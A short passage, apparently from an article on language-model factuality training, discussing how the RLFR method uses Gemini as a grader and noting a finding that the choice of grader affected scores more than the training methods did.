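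RLFR avoids at least part of the first problem, because Gemini also checks whether each claim fits its context. In one test answer, Gemini rejected a mention of a real Supreme Court case that was irrelevant to the question. The choice of grader is a bigger concern, because RLFR's 58% reduction has been measured only with Gemini, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing the grader or the source of evidence affected scores more than any of the five training methods did.
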